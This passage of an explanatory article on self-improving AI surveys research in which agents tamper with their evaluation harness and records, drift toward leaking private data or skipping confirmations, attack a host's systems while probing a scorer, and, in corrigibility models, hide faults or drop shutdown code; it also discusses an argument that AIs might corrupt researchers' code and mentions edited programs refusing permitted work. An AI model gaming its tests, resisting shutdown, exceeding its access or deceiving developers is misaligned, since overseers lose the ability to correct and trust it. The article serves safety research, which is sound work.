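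Some of the mismatch probably comes from noise in the tests. If an agent had an even chance of solving each of 60 tasks, its score could easily fall between 43 and 57 per cent. Real scores should vary less, because an agent will solve some tasks every time and others never, but a difference of a few points between two agents may still be due to chance. The pooled measure draws on more results, which Wang, Piękos and colleagues note as an advantage. An agent with many descendants also has more chances to produce one with a high score. The correlations therefore show that an agent's measured score is a poor predictor of how its descendants perform, but they don't show how much better a predictor its true ability would be.

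The direct comparison between systems is also close. All three started from the same agent, which solved 40 per cent of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and each had up to 800 attempts at test tasks. The best agents solved 56.7 per cent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, 53.3 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0 for SICA, which ran into repeated errors partway through. The gap between the first two is two tasks. They differ more clearly in computing time, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On unseen tasks from a related benchmark, the resulting agent solved 40.1 per cent, compared with 34.8 for the original agent.

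Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that a perfect measure of an agent's line of descendants would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions in their setting. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests can start afresh each time, that finding proofs uses none of the budget and that every modification uses one unit of it. These assumptions leave out any damage done along the way, which is reasonable for practice problems on a closed computer but would not be for an agent that maintained an energy grid. The measure also covers later generations but still relies on test scores, so if an agent passed on a trick for gaming the test, its whole line would appear productive.

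### Auditing the changes

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for changes of this kind in the published records of five systems. They define harness tampering as an edit that makes an agent appear better without making it more capable, or that breaks a requirement such as keeping complete records or staying within permitted access. A language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, checked each round's changes and flagged suspected tampering.

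| System | Rounds with at least one flagged edit | Flagged edits per round |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS, which searches for agent designs | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne, an automated research system | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow, which searches for workflows | 18.3% | 0.18 |

ScientistOne is a borderline case, because its agents edit the files and settings for their research tasks but not their own harness. HyperAgents can change more than the Darwin Gödel Machine can. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that agents in HyperAgents can edit the procedure that produces the modifications. In HyperAgents, 59 per cent of the flagged edits affected how the system evaluated results. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the largest share of flagged edits, 30 per cent, affected how the system recorded results.

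Many of the flagged edits remained in the final best agents, which carried an average of 5.2 in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some were made in the first ten rounds and were still present after 80 or 100. AFlow, which ran for 20 rounds or fewer, averaged 0.3, and there were no flagged edits in the histories of several of its final agents. The five systems differ in their tasks, models and length of run, so it is unclear which of these explains the difference in averages.

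These percentages depend on how reliable the auditor was. To measure that, Wang, Zhang and Shao planted known cases of tampering in real code changes, each paired with a harmless edit at the same place. Luna found 74.9 per cent of the planted cases and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless edits. A round can contain many edits, and if each harmless edit had a 6.3 per cent chance of a false alarm, a clean round with ten of them would be flagged almost half the time. This probably overstates the problem, since the planted edits closely resembled tampering and most ordinary edits would not. Although the auditor also missed a quarter of the planted cases, the table doesn't show that the Darwin Gödel Machine cheated in 63 per cent of its rounds.

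Readers may also take "tampering" to mean more than the study measured. The term is deliberately defined without regard to intent, so it would include an honest mistake that left an item out of a record. Human programmers make such mistakes too, and the audit didn't compare the agents' edits with code that people wrote, so it doesn't show that self-improvement makes these edits more common. The rates also don't show how many points the flagged edits added to any score. The evolved agents' gains on other benchmarks suggest that most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement was real.

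The most useful result for designers is how long the edits persisted. Selecting agents by score does not remove an edit that distorts a record if the agent carrying it scores well. Some newer systems add another check. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, a paper of September 2026, describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a second agent reviews the coding agent's work before the full test. The reviewer evolves along with the coding agent, so its standards can change too.

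### Useful updates with unsafe effects

An agent can also genuinely improve at its tasks while becoming less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-improvement "misevolution" when it takes an unintended and possibly harmful direction. They found it even in agents that used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and others introduced security weaknesses when they wrote and reused tools.

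Language-model agents rarely behave exactly the same way twice, so a failure after an update may have nothing to do with the update. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to the earlier study in *SEABENCH*. They try to address it by pairing every self-updating agent with a control agent that uses the same model but never updates itself.

Their agents work as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to invented emails, calendars, and financial and health records. Each of the 48 test sequences begins with five ordinary tasks. The agent receives feedback on whether it completed each one, but never on safety, and can then rewrite one part of its harness (its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools). The researchers then switch off updating and give the agent and its twin five further tasks, all of which an assistant can complete safely.

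The agents that had updated themselves completed 47.2 per cent of these later tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for their twins. They also behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, while the twins never did. One agent had written a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. Others turned a shortcut from one task into a rule for all tasks, or treated urgency as permission to skip a confirmation. Agents that could rewrite their tools behaved unsafely most often, in 55.8 per cent of tests, compared with 38.8 per cent for those that could rewrite their standing instructions and 37.1 per cent for those that could rewrite their memory.

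The twins' perfect record results from how the researchers chose the tests. They kept initial tests that an agent without updates had passed safely, then revised them to find versions that the updated agent failed and its twin did not. Such a search would find examples even if updating had no effect. Across all the versions they tried, the twin failed alone about 7 per cent of the time, and the updated agent would do the same if it were no different. With six versions of each test, and assuming independent results, the search would then find at least one version that only the updated agent failed for about 35 per cent of the tests.

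Das and colleagues therefore also asked a language model whether each failure could be traced to an earlier update, which should have removed many of the accidental ones. The judge, Kimi K2.5, was also one of the three models under test. The count over every version of every test, including those the search discarded, is a better guide to the size of the effect. The updated agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32.2 per cent, and their twins in 833, or 24.3 per cent. On 514 versions only the updated agent failed, and on 242 only the twin did. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

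Updating seems to have raised an already high failure rate by about eight percentage points. The increase may be smaller in ordinary use, because the search kept revising the tests to catch the updated agents. The design also can't show which update caused a particular failure. Das and colleagues note that this would require a twin that differed from the agent only in that update.

The experiment still comes close to the situation that the theorems about proxies describe. The feedback covered task completion, but the designers also cared about privacy and permission. The agents got better at completing tasks and worse at respecting privacy and permission. Nobody had tried to corrupt the agents, and the decline did not require them to be hostile. Every test had a safe solution, so the agents could have improved without these failures. The failure rate also depended heavily on the model, with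 GPT 5.6 Luna failing in 30.0 per cent of the selected tests and Kimi K2.5 in 60.8 per cent.

### When an old approval outlives its reasons

A change that passes a thorough test can become dangerous later because conditions have changed. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that must check whether an action is authorized before carrying it out. A language model repeatedly edits each program, usually to make it use fewer resources or easier to maintain. In each round, it writes two new versions, and a gate admits only those that pass the tests.

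In one example, the original program checks for permission before every action. An edited version saves time by storing the result and checking again only when the version number on the user's access token changes. It passes every test. Later, the service introduces delegated permission, which somebody further up the chain of delegation can withdraw without changing that number. The original program still works correctly, but the edited one keeps acting on withdrawn permission.

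Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced changes of this kind after four rounds of editing in 72 separate histories. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 became unsafe, although all had passed every earlier test. The programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had edited tended to refuse permitted work instead, and those that Qwen3 Coder had edited remained correct. The unedited originals also remained correct under the same new conditions, so the failures must have come from the edits.

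The next experiment tested whether the system would stop using an unsafe program once new tests had exposed it. It covered 48 more histories and used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents and updating the archive. When the system chose what to run by its stored scores, it was still using an unsafe program after 100 edits in 22 of the 48 histories, although all 22 archives contained a correct one. The stored scores accurately recorded the old test results but were no longer good estimates of each program's worth.

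In a comparison with 60 edits per condition, the researchers rescored the archive using the new tests and let the search continue. None of the 48 programs selected after rescoring was unsafe on those tests. On a separate set of tests with new combinations of events, 3 were unsafe, compared with 25 when the system used old scores. Rescoring solved most of the problem, and the remaining failures came from gaps in the tests.

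They also found that a gate can reject every bad proposal and still leave people exposed to an unsafe program. This happens when the current program and both new versions fail the tests, and the rule is to keep the current program after a rejection. Starting from 42 failed programs, all three versions failed in 6 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor and in 8 with Sonnet. All 14 programs stayed unsafe under that rule, while returning to the original program restored safety in every case. Schmidhuber's machine similarly keeps its current program by default when it finds no proof.

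The comparisons in this study are unusually clean because both sides often had the same programs, proposals and test results and differed only in the rule for choosing what to run. But the researchers decided what would change in the environment, and they chose something that an efficient program might plausibly have ignored, so the figure of 22 in 48 does not estimate how often this happens in working software. The tasks were also narrow, the original programs were correct, and the model doing the editing never changed. In a separate test, a change in the rules made every stored program invalid, and the system had to pause until the editor produced one that passed. An agent that had also rewritten its editor or its gate could be harder to restore.

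### What AI companies do now

AI companies already use their models for much of the work on the next ones. In September 2026, Anthropic published a post on the pace of AI development, which Reuters covered in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. By its count, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. The audit and the authorization study are relevant wherever supervisors rely on test scores to decide what to keep, although a model that helps to build its successor is not applying a formal rule to its own code.

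Agents that pursue a score can also do harm without modifying themselves. In July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The incident is evidence about proxies, not about rules for accepting rewrites. If the agents had also been rewriting themselves, repairing the scorer and the sandbox would not have been enough, because the investigators would also have had to check what the agents had passed on to later versions.

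## What remedies are proposed, and who doubts the problem?

Hiding a scorer's code, rescoring an archive and lengthening a test each address one way a self-modifying agent can go wrong. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, divide the wider problem similarly. In their 2018 review, Everitt and colleagues compare several institutes' research plans and find that many cover the same groups of problems. Three of these groups concern self-modification most directly: giving the agent the right goal, making it keep that goal, and making it cooperate when people try to fix a mistake in its design.

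Demski and Garrabrant use the term "robust delegation" for the problem an agent faces when it hands work to a more intelligent successor. The first agent decides exactly what to build, but once the successor is running, its greater intelligence gives it the advantage. People who build AI are in the first agent's position, and so is an AI that rewrites itself. To delegate safely, the first agent has to trust reasoning that it cannot follow in detail, get the successor to learn its goals, and keep the ability to correct it.

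| Part of the problem | What a solution would do for the heating controller | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the goal | Make the formula count the bedrooms as well as the hall | A later version could drop the bedrooms again |
| Keeping the goal stable | Make every later version use the same formula | If the formula omits the bedrooms, every version will omit them |
| Keeping the agent correctable | Make it accept the engineer's frost-protection patch | The engineer has to notice the fault and write the right patch |
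| Trusting successors | Let it approve a faster program without predicting every setting | The faster program is only as good as the goal it serves |

An agent that perfectly protects its goal from change also prevents its engineers from correcting that goal. Much of the work on remedies therefore looks for ways to keep goals stable while still allowing correction.

### Building an agent that lets people switch it off

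In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues list four requirements for a correctable agent. It should tolerate, and preferably help with, people's attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not deceive or manipulate those people. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least tell someone about them. It should also preserve these behaviors when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

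One obvious remedy is to add penalties to the agent's utility function for lying, blocking the off switch and so on. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still gain by misleading its programmers, so it would have a reason to look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare this remedy to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to resist correction.

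To see what that requires, they study an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written a normal utility function, which may contain mistakes, and a second one that rewards shutting down. They must combine the two so that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, has no reason to prevent or cause a press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise does its normal work.

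Suppose the programmers give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down. Its normal work is worth 10 points, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. The agent can lower that chance to 10 per cent by hiding a fault, or raise it to 90 per cent by misbehaving. Either trick makes its normal work worth 1 point less, but the agent loses that point only if nobody presses the button.

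| Reward for shutting down | Expected total with no trick | If it hides the fault | If it provokes a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent hides its fault if the reward is too small, and misbehaves until someone switches it off if the reward is too large. A reward of 10 works only while normal work is also worth 10. If luck raises the value of its work to 30, the agent gets 27.1 points for hiding the fault and 20 for being honest.

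Utility indifference is a way of keeping the two sides equal as circumstances change. Soares and colleagues examine a version of a technique by Stuart Armstrong, whose earlier report was, according to the LessWrong page *Utility indifference*, the first technical proposal for the shutdown problem, though not a successful one. In the version they examine, an agent that has taken action a and then sees someone press the button receives its shutdown utility plus a correction:

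f(a) = E[normal utility | no press, a] − E[shutdown utility | press, a]

The first term compensates the agent for the work it would have done, and the second cancels whatever it expects to receive for shutting down. Whatever action the agent takes, it therefore expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. It still shuts down after a press, because by then the correction is fixed and only the shutdown utility depends on what it does next. It also won't give up any normal utility just to change the chance of a press.

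### How a rewrite can lose the off switch

The correction also makes the agent indifferent to whether its off switch works. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could include code that safely halts the machines when someone presses the off switch. Suppose leaving this code out saves a trivial amount of work, and the shutdown utility is −1,000 if the machines keep running after a press.

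| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses | 10 | 10.01 |
| Shutdown utility if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 10 | 1,010.01 |
| Total if somebody presses | 10 | 10.01 |

The correction offsets the whole penalty, so the agent leaves the code out to gain a hundredth of a point. It would do the same if the penalty were a million points. An agent rewriting its own program would make the same calculation and delete its shutdown routine to save a little memory. Keeping its utility function unchanged wouldn't help, because that function assigns no value to a working shutdown switch. Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, which can lead it to take bad gambles.

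A second failure comes from the condition "no press" in the formula. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button has not been pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press it.

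Soares and colleagues think the coin problem may be fixable. An agent that reasoned about what its actions cause would see that the arm has no effect on the coin. Losing the shutdown button looks harder to prevent. The designers want the agent to behave exactly like a normal agent until someone presses the button, but they also want it to keep the button working, which a normal agent would put no effort into. If they tell it to preserve the button above all else, it may use most of its resources repeatedly checking the wiring. They would have to decide how much effort the button is worth, and it isn't clear what the right amount is. Even "shut down" is hard to define for an agent halfway through constructing a building, since stopping every crane at once could hurt people nearby.

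These results concern one family of formulas and do not prove that a correctable agent is impossible. *The Shutdown Problem* reports further theorems that make the difficulty precise, and proposes agents with incomplete preferences. Someone who can't decide between two jobs may still be undecided after one employer offers another £100, whereas someone who valued them equally would take the job with the extra money. An agent that is similarly undecided between being switched off today and being switched off next week might not use resources to bring about either. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes making shutdown the agent's goal, and argues that this design can avoid the danger that the agent will manipulate people into pressing the button. Both proposals still have to address whether a self-modifying agent would build the incomplete preferences, or the goal of shutdown, into its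 next version.

### Leaving the agent unsure of its goal

An agent that knows it may be mistaken about what people want has a reason to let them stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models this with a robot that can act at once in a way that prevents the human from intervening, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the plan is worth 10 points to the human if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and switching off is worth 0. The robot has the same goal as the human and assigns probability p to the plan being good. If it acts at once, its expected score is 10p − 10(1 − p). If it waits and the human always judges correctly, a bad plan scores 0, so the expected score is 10p. If the human judges wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, the expected score from waiting is 10p − 10e.

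| Robot's confidence in the plan | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In this example, waiting beats acting whenever the human's error rate is lower than the robot's chance of being wrong. If the human errs one time in ten, the robot defers when it is 80 per cent sure but not when it is 95 per cent sure. Higher stakes favour waiting. If a bad plan would lose 1,000 points instead of 10, even a robot that was 99 per cent sure would wait for any human who was right at least slightly more than half the time.

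*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that the useful range of uncertainty can be narrow. A robot that is too certain, and knows that its human is irrational, has less reason to allow the switch. A very uncertain robot waits for permission so often that it is little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the robot learn from what the human communicates before deciding. It proves that the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, so the paper warns against building AI on learning methods that ignore uncertainty. Uncertainty is not always enough, as the robot with 95 per cent confidence shows.

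The protection can weaken as the robot learns. If experience raises its confidence in a plan from 80 to 95 per cent while the human still makes one mistake in ten, the robot stops deferring even though its code hasn't changed. This is reasonable if the robot has learned correctly, since a human who vetoes good plans does some harm. But the robot would also stop deferring if a rewrite of its code merely made it overconfident.

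Soares and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that uncertainty about the goal protects people only when it covers the part the designers got wrong. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximize people's internal satisfaction and leave it to find out what produces satisfaction. They expect to be able to correct it by saying that they are dissatisfied. The agent might instead investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist being turned off because that would end the supply of drugs. It is uncertain about how to produce satisfaction, but not about whether satisfaction was the right thing to ask for. In terms of the off-switch game, it would count each attempt to stop the drugging as a human error, so the more people objected, the less reliable it would consider their judgement.

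### Learning values instead of writing them

In value learning, much as in Dewey's proposal, the agent uses people's words and actions to judge which of many possible goals is right. The heating controller could learn in this way whether a resident cares mainly about warmth or mainly about the bill, and nobody would have to write a formula that trades degrees against pounds. Suppose it starts by thinking the two equally likely, and then she turns the heating down. A person who cared about the bill would do that 80 per cent of the time, say, and a person who cared about warmth 20 per cent of the time. The controller should then be 80 per cent sure that she cares about the bill. If she does it on three separate days, it should be about 98 per cent sure.

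The method depends on the figures of 80 and 20, which describe how people with each goal behave, including how often they make mistakes. If the dial has confusing markings and most people turn it the wrong way, the figures should be reversed, and three turns of the dial should leave the controller 98 per cent sure that the resident wants warmth. More evidence of the same kind makes the agent surer of whichever conclusion its assumptions favour, and her use of the dial can't by itself show which assumptions are right. If she also complained of the cold, the controller could check its assumptions against that.

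Demski and Garrabrant write that, from the successor's point of view, the task is to respect the goals of something "stupid, manipulable, and not even using the right ontology". An ontology is the set of things a description of the world refers to. If the designers' description of comfort refers to "rooms" and a later version of the controller models only airflow, it has to work out what the designers meant by a room. Manipulation may be the more immediate danger. A controller that showed the resident alarming forecasts of her bill could get her to turn the heating down, then conclude that she doesn't mind the cold.

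Value learning is a good way to avoid having to write everything down in advance, and it would have helped with the hall thermometer if the residents had complained about their bedrooms. But the designers still have to get the rule for interpreting people right at the start, as with any agent that learns its goal.

### Limiting how far the agent can drift

The remedies so far try to give the agent the right reasons. A more practical one is to monitor the agent's behaviour and stop the self-modification if that behaviour changes too much. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a system's answers have moved from those of the original model, checks the answers against fixed requirements, and estimates the risk that earlier gains will be lost.

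Their Goal Drift Index is a weighted average of four kinds of change, each on its own scale:

drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

The drift score combines four weighted terms. The first compares the meanings of answers, which a language model represents as lists of numbers. The second compares the spread of recent answers, the third covers features such as length and layout, and the fourth compares how often particular words occur. The researchers used a small set of trial tasks to set the weights and a drift limit of 0.44. The improvement process stops if drift exceeds this limit, if the system breaks all its requirements in one cycle, if the risk of losing earlier gains becomes too high, or if quality stops changing.

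Always comparing the system with its first version is a strength because it can catch small changes that add up. If each of ten changes moved the system by 0.05 in the same direction, a check on each step would detect nothing unusual, but the total drift could reach 0.5 and trigger the limit.

Sahoo and colleagues tested the method on 189 tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small language model, for up to 20 cycles per task:

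| Kind of task | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift | Broken requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Invented facts accounted for 91 of the 170 broken requirements, and overconfidence for 48. Truthfulness improved the least and drifted the most. Sahoo and colleagues suggest stopping after five to seven cycles, because the early cycles brought most of the gain with little drift.

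The results are encouraging, but they don't show that the monitoring kept the system safe, because the researchers never ran the same tasks without it. They say only that an unmonitored system would probably have drifted more. The paper also gives two conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled down within the limit of 20 cycles, 27.5 and 91.5 per cent. Each cycle gave the model a new prompt based on an assessment of its last answer, which is a much milder kind of self-improvement than rewriting the program that chooses and checks the changes.

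A drift limit also measures change rather than harm. If a medical answer changed from "10 mg" to "100 mg", the index might hardly move, because the layout and almost all the words would stay the same. Replacing a confused answer with a correct one could move it considerably. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to the original model gives no protection if that model was already misaligned. The engineer's correction to a controller that ignores the bedrooms, for example, would register as drift. The researchers also warn that human oversight may fail with highly capable or deceptive systems, and they call their method necessary but not sufficient.

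### Do the theorems describe trained models?

Many of the theorems concern an agent that consults a utility function, and some require it to prove a statement before it acts. A trained language model does neither in any obvious way. Its developers adjust billions of numbers until it scores well on a training objective, but the finished model need not contain or refer to that objective. On this view, a theorem about how an agent treats its utility function can't be applied to such a model, because nobody can say what its utility function is.

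An experiment cited in Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) supports the objection. Researchers trained a program to open chests in a virtual world, rewarding it only for each chest it opened. Each chest needed a key, and during training chests always outnumbered keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the program still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were worthless. It had learned to collect keys, which its objective did not reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

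Some critics go further and doubt that powerful AI has to be an agent. Everitt and colleagues report Eric Drexler's view that a research process increasingly carried out by AI tools could become superhuman without any part of it pursuing long-term goals. They also report that Nick Bostrom and the writer Gwern disagree, arguing that competing organizations will have strong reasons to turn tools into agents, since an assistant that can take on more tasks is more useful. A collection of specialized tools might also behave like an agent even if none of its parts does.

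The objection is strong, but it doesn't affect all the results equally. Theorems about goal preservation and utility indifference depend on the agent having a utility function. The results on gates need only a program that accepts or rejects updates, and self-improving systems have such programs around their language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, for example, has an explicit rule for choosing agents, regardless of what goals, if any, the language model inside them has. The possibility that an agent learned the wrong goal in training isn't reassuring either, because its designers then lose the guarantee that an ideal agent keeps their formula, and are left with an unknown goal that the agent may or may not keep.

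Soares and colleagues claimed that a difficulty that persists in a very simple case deserves attention before anyone relies on a complicated one. They did not claim that their models resembled future machines, and they wrote that the framework in which people eventually describe corrigible reasoning will probably look nothing like their own.

Experiments could partly test how well the utility-function model fits a trained system. Researchers could offer the system changes that conflict with what it seems to pursue, and see whether it gives up some of its score to avoid them. The theorems about stable goals would be a poor guide to the system if its choices varied with the wording of the offer, and a better one if it resisted consistently across many situations. The theorems would remain valid either way, but they would apply to fewer or more real systems.

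### Would a capable AI avoid improving itself?

Salib accepts the usual arguments about the dangers of AI and uses them to argue against the expectation that AI will improve itself. A more capable successor with a different goal threatens the AI that built it for the same reasons it threatens people, so an AI that understood this would hold back from building one. When Salib writes that an AI would "fear" its successor, he means only that it would act to avoid the danger.

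An AI might be able to avoid the problem by copying its goal into the new version. But suppose its objective rewards it for the paper clips that it makes itself. A successor with an exact copy of this objective would be rewarded only for its own paper clips, so it would have a reason to take the first AI's steel. Sharing a single objective removes that rivalry but leaves the risk of misgeneralization. The first AI might have learned in training to value bending metal because doing so earned it reward. A successor trained on the same objective might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. The successor would score better on the official objective, but it would use the first AI's metal for a purpose the first AI doesn't share. An AI that retrained itself instead of building a second machine would face the same risk.

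Whether an AI holds back then depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognizing the danger, improving itself, and making sure that a successor shares its goals. Salib expects them in that order. To recognize the danger, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a successor might have different ones. To improve itself, it also needs advanced research skills. Few of the capable AIs that could be built would share a given goal, so he expects AIs to discover many ways to build capable successors before they find a safe one. He predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the choice is left to the AIs, which would give people time to solve the alignment problem first.

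The argument depends on how likely a successor is to share the AI's goal. Suppose an AI expects 5 points if it stays as it is, 10 if it builds a successor that shares its goal, and 0 if the successor has another goal. It should build the successor only if the chance of a shared goal is above one half. This is the comparison a meliorizing agent makes, with a realistic estimate of the risk of a different goal included.

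Critics answer that many improvements are much safer than this. A faster processor might raise the total only to 6, but with a 99 per cent chance of leaving the goal intact, its expected value is 5.94, so the AI accepts it. The AI could also run temporary copies and delete them after each task, or keep a backup and make its changes in small steps. Salib agrees that better hardware is relatively low-risk, but points out that it might require building a chip factory, which people might notice, and that even a large increase in speed could change an AI's priorities. A backup is useful only if something restores it, and a successor with new goals would have no reason to restore it.

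An AI with little to lose also has less reason to be cautious. If its developers are 90 per cent likely to replace it soon, staying as it is brings an expected 0.5 points. A successor that could escape replacement but had only a 10 per cent chance of sharing the AI's goal would bring an expected 1 point, so the AI would do better to build it.

Another reply is that caution would restrain the AIs that people have most reason to trust, while those with crude goals went ahead. An agent that wants as many paper clips as possible, no matter who makes them, has only one thing to check in a successor, but an agent that cares about people's health, freedom and friendships has much more to check and much more to lose from a small error. This objection is serious for agents whose goal is an explicit formula, because they can copy the formula and may be able to prove that a faster program still serves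 it. It is weaker for trained systems, because even a simple goal can be hard for them to preserve. The metal-bending AI can't find its simple goal among its billions of parameters or reliably train it into a successor.

Salib's scenario would not be entirely reassuring even if it came true. An AI that learned how to pass on its own goals could resume improving itself, whether or not those goals were good for people. He also suggests that AIs might prevent humans from building anything more capable, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs to researchers' code. That could protect people from a dangerous superintelligence, but the AIs would be deceiving their developers, which researchers working on corrigibility try to prevent.

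The central disagreement is about two empirical questions: how often a capable system's successors share its goals, and whether the system can tell. Existing self-improving agents provide little evidence on the second, because researchers set them the task of editing their own programs and gave them no realistic choice to refuse. AI companies' use of models to build later models is not a clean test either, since people decide that the work should go ahead. Salib's argument is about a system that recognizes the danger to its own goals and can decline.

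### Is it safe to begin?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI builds a better AI, which then builds an even better one. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, concludes that people do not yet understand the risks of this process well enough to say that it is safe. He doesn't claim to know that it will end badly.

Conitzer describes a meeting organized by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where his group tried to list the conditions under which proceeding would make sense. Suggestions ranged from concrete steps, such as repairing weaknesses in computer security, to broad goals, such as understanding how to align more advanced systems with the good of humanity. One was to make sure that the resulting AI would not spread through the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the list was so varied because people were imagining different outcomes. If the process takes off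 at all, the mildest outcome is that AI becomes much better at what it already does, such as proving theorems and breaking into computers. In a more extreme outcome, it also runs factories and robots but still reasons in ways that people can follow. In the most extreme, its concepts are beyond human understanding, and asking people for guidance would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

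Most of the proposed remedies rely on people's judgement at some point. The off-switch game requires a human who is right more often than the robot expects to be, and value learning requires behaviour that reveals what people want. Both could work in the mildest case and fail in the most extreme one, where people would no longer know what they were approving.

Some researchers hope to have AI do the alignment research. Conitzer welcomes the help but doubts that people can hand over the work completely. They would still have to get one last piece of alignment work right, building the AI that does the research, and he doubts that they can without a clear picture of what might go wrong. He thinks such a system is better than nothing if someone is going to start the process anyway, but he regards relying on it as a desperate gamble.

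He also asks why developers might start before they are ready. In his simplest model, each of two developers gains 1 by starting, and each start does an expected harm r to both. Starting therefore changes a developer's result by 1 − r, whatever the other does.

| Expected harm r from each start | Result for one that starts alone | Result for each if both start | Result if neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|
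| 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 3/2 | −1/2 | −2 | 0 |

At 1/4 both developers start and both benefit. At 3/4 each still does better by starting, but both end up worse off than if neither had, which game theorists call a Prisoner's Dilemma. At 3/2 starting is a mistake even for a selfish developer.

The last case changes if the harms don't add up, for instance because recursive self-improvement is either fatal or harmless no matter who begins it. With r at 3/2, a developer whose rival has started gets −1/2 by joining and −3/2 by holding back. Both would be content to hold back if each expected the other to. Conitzer compares them to two neighbours in a house that may be highly flammable, each of whom lights candles because the other is doing so anyway. He thinks they should be able to agree to stop.

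The size of r is an empirical question, but no one can answer it by running the process many times and counting the failures. Researchers can at least test whether a system breaks into computers or disables its monitors, which is the mildest outcome, but according to Conitzer, no one yet knows what to measure for the most extreme one.
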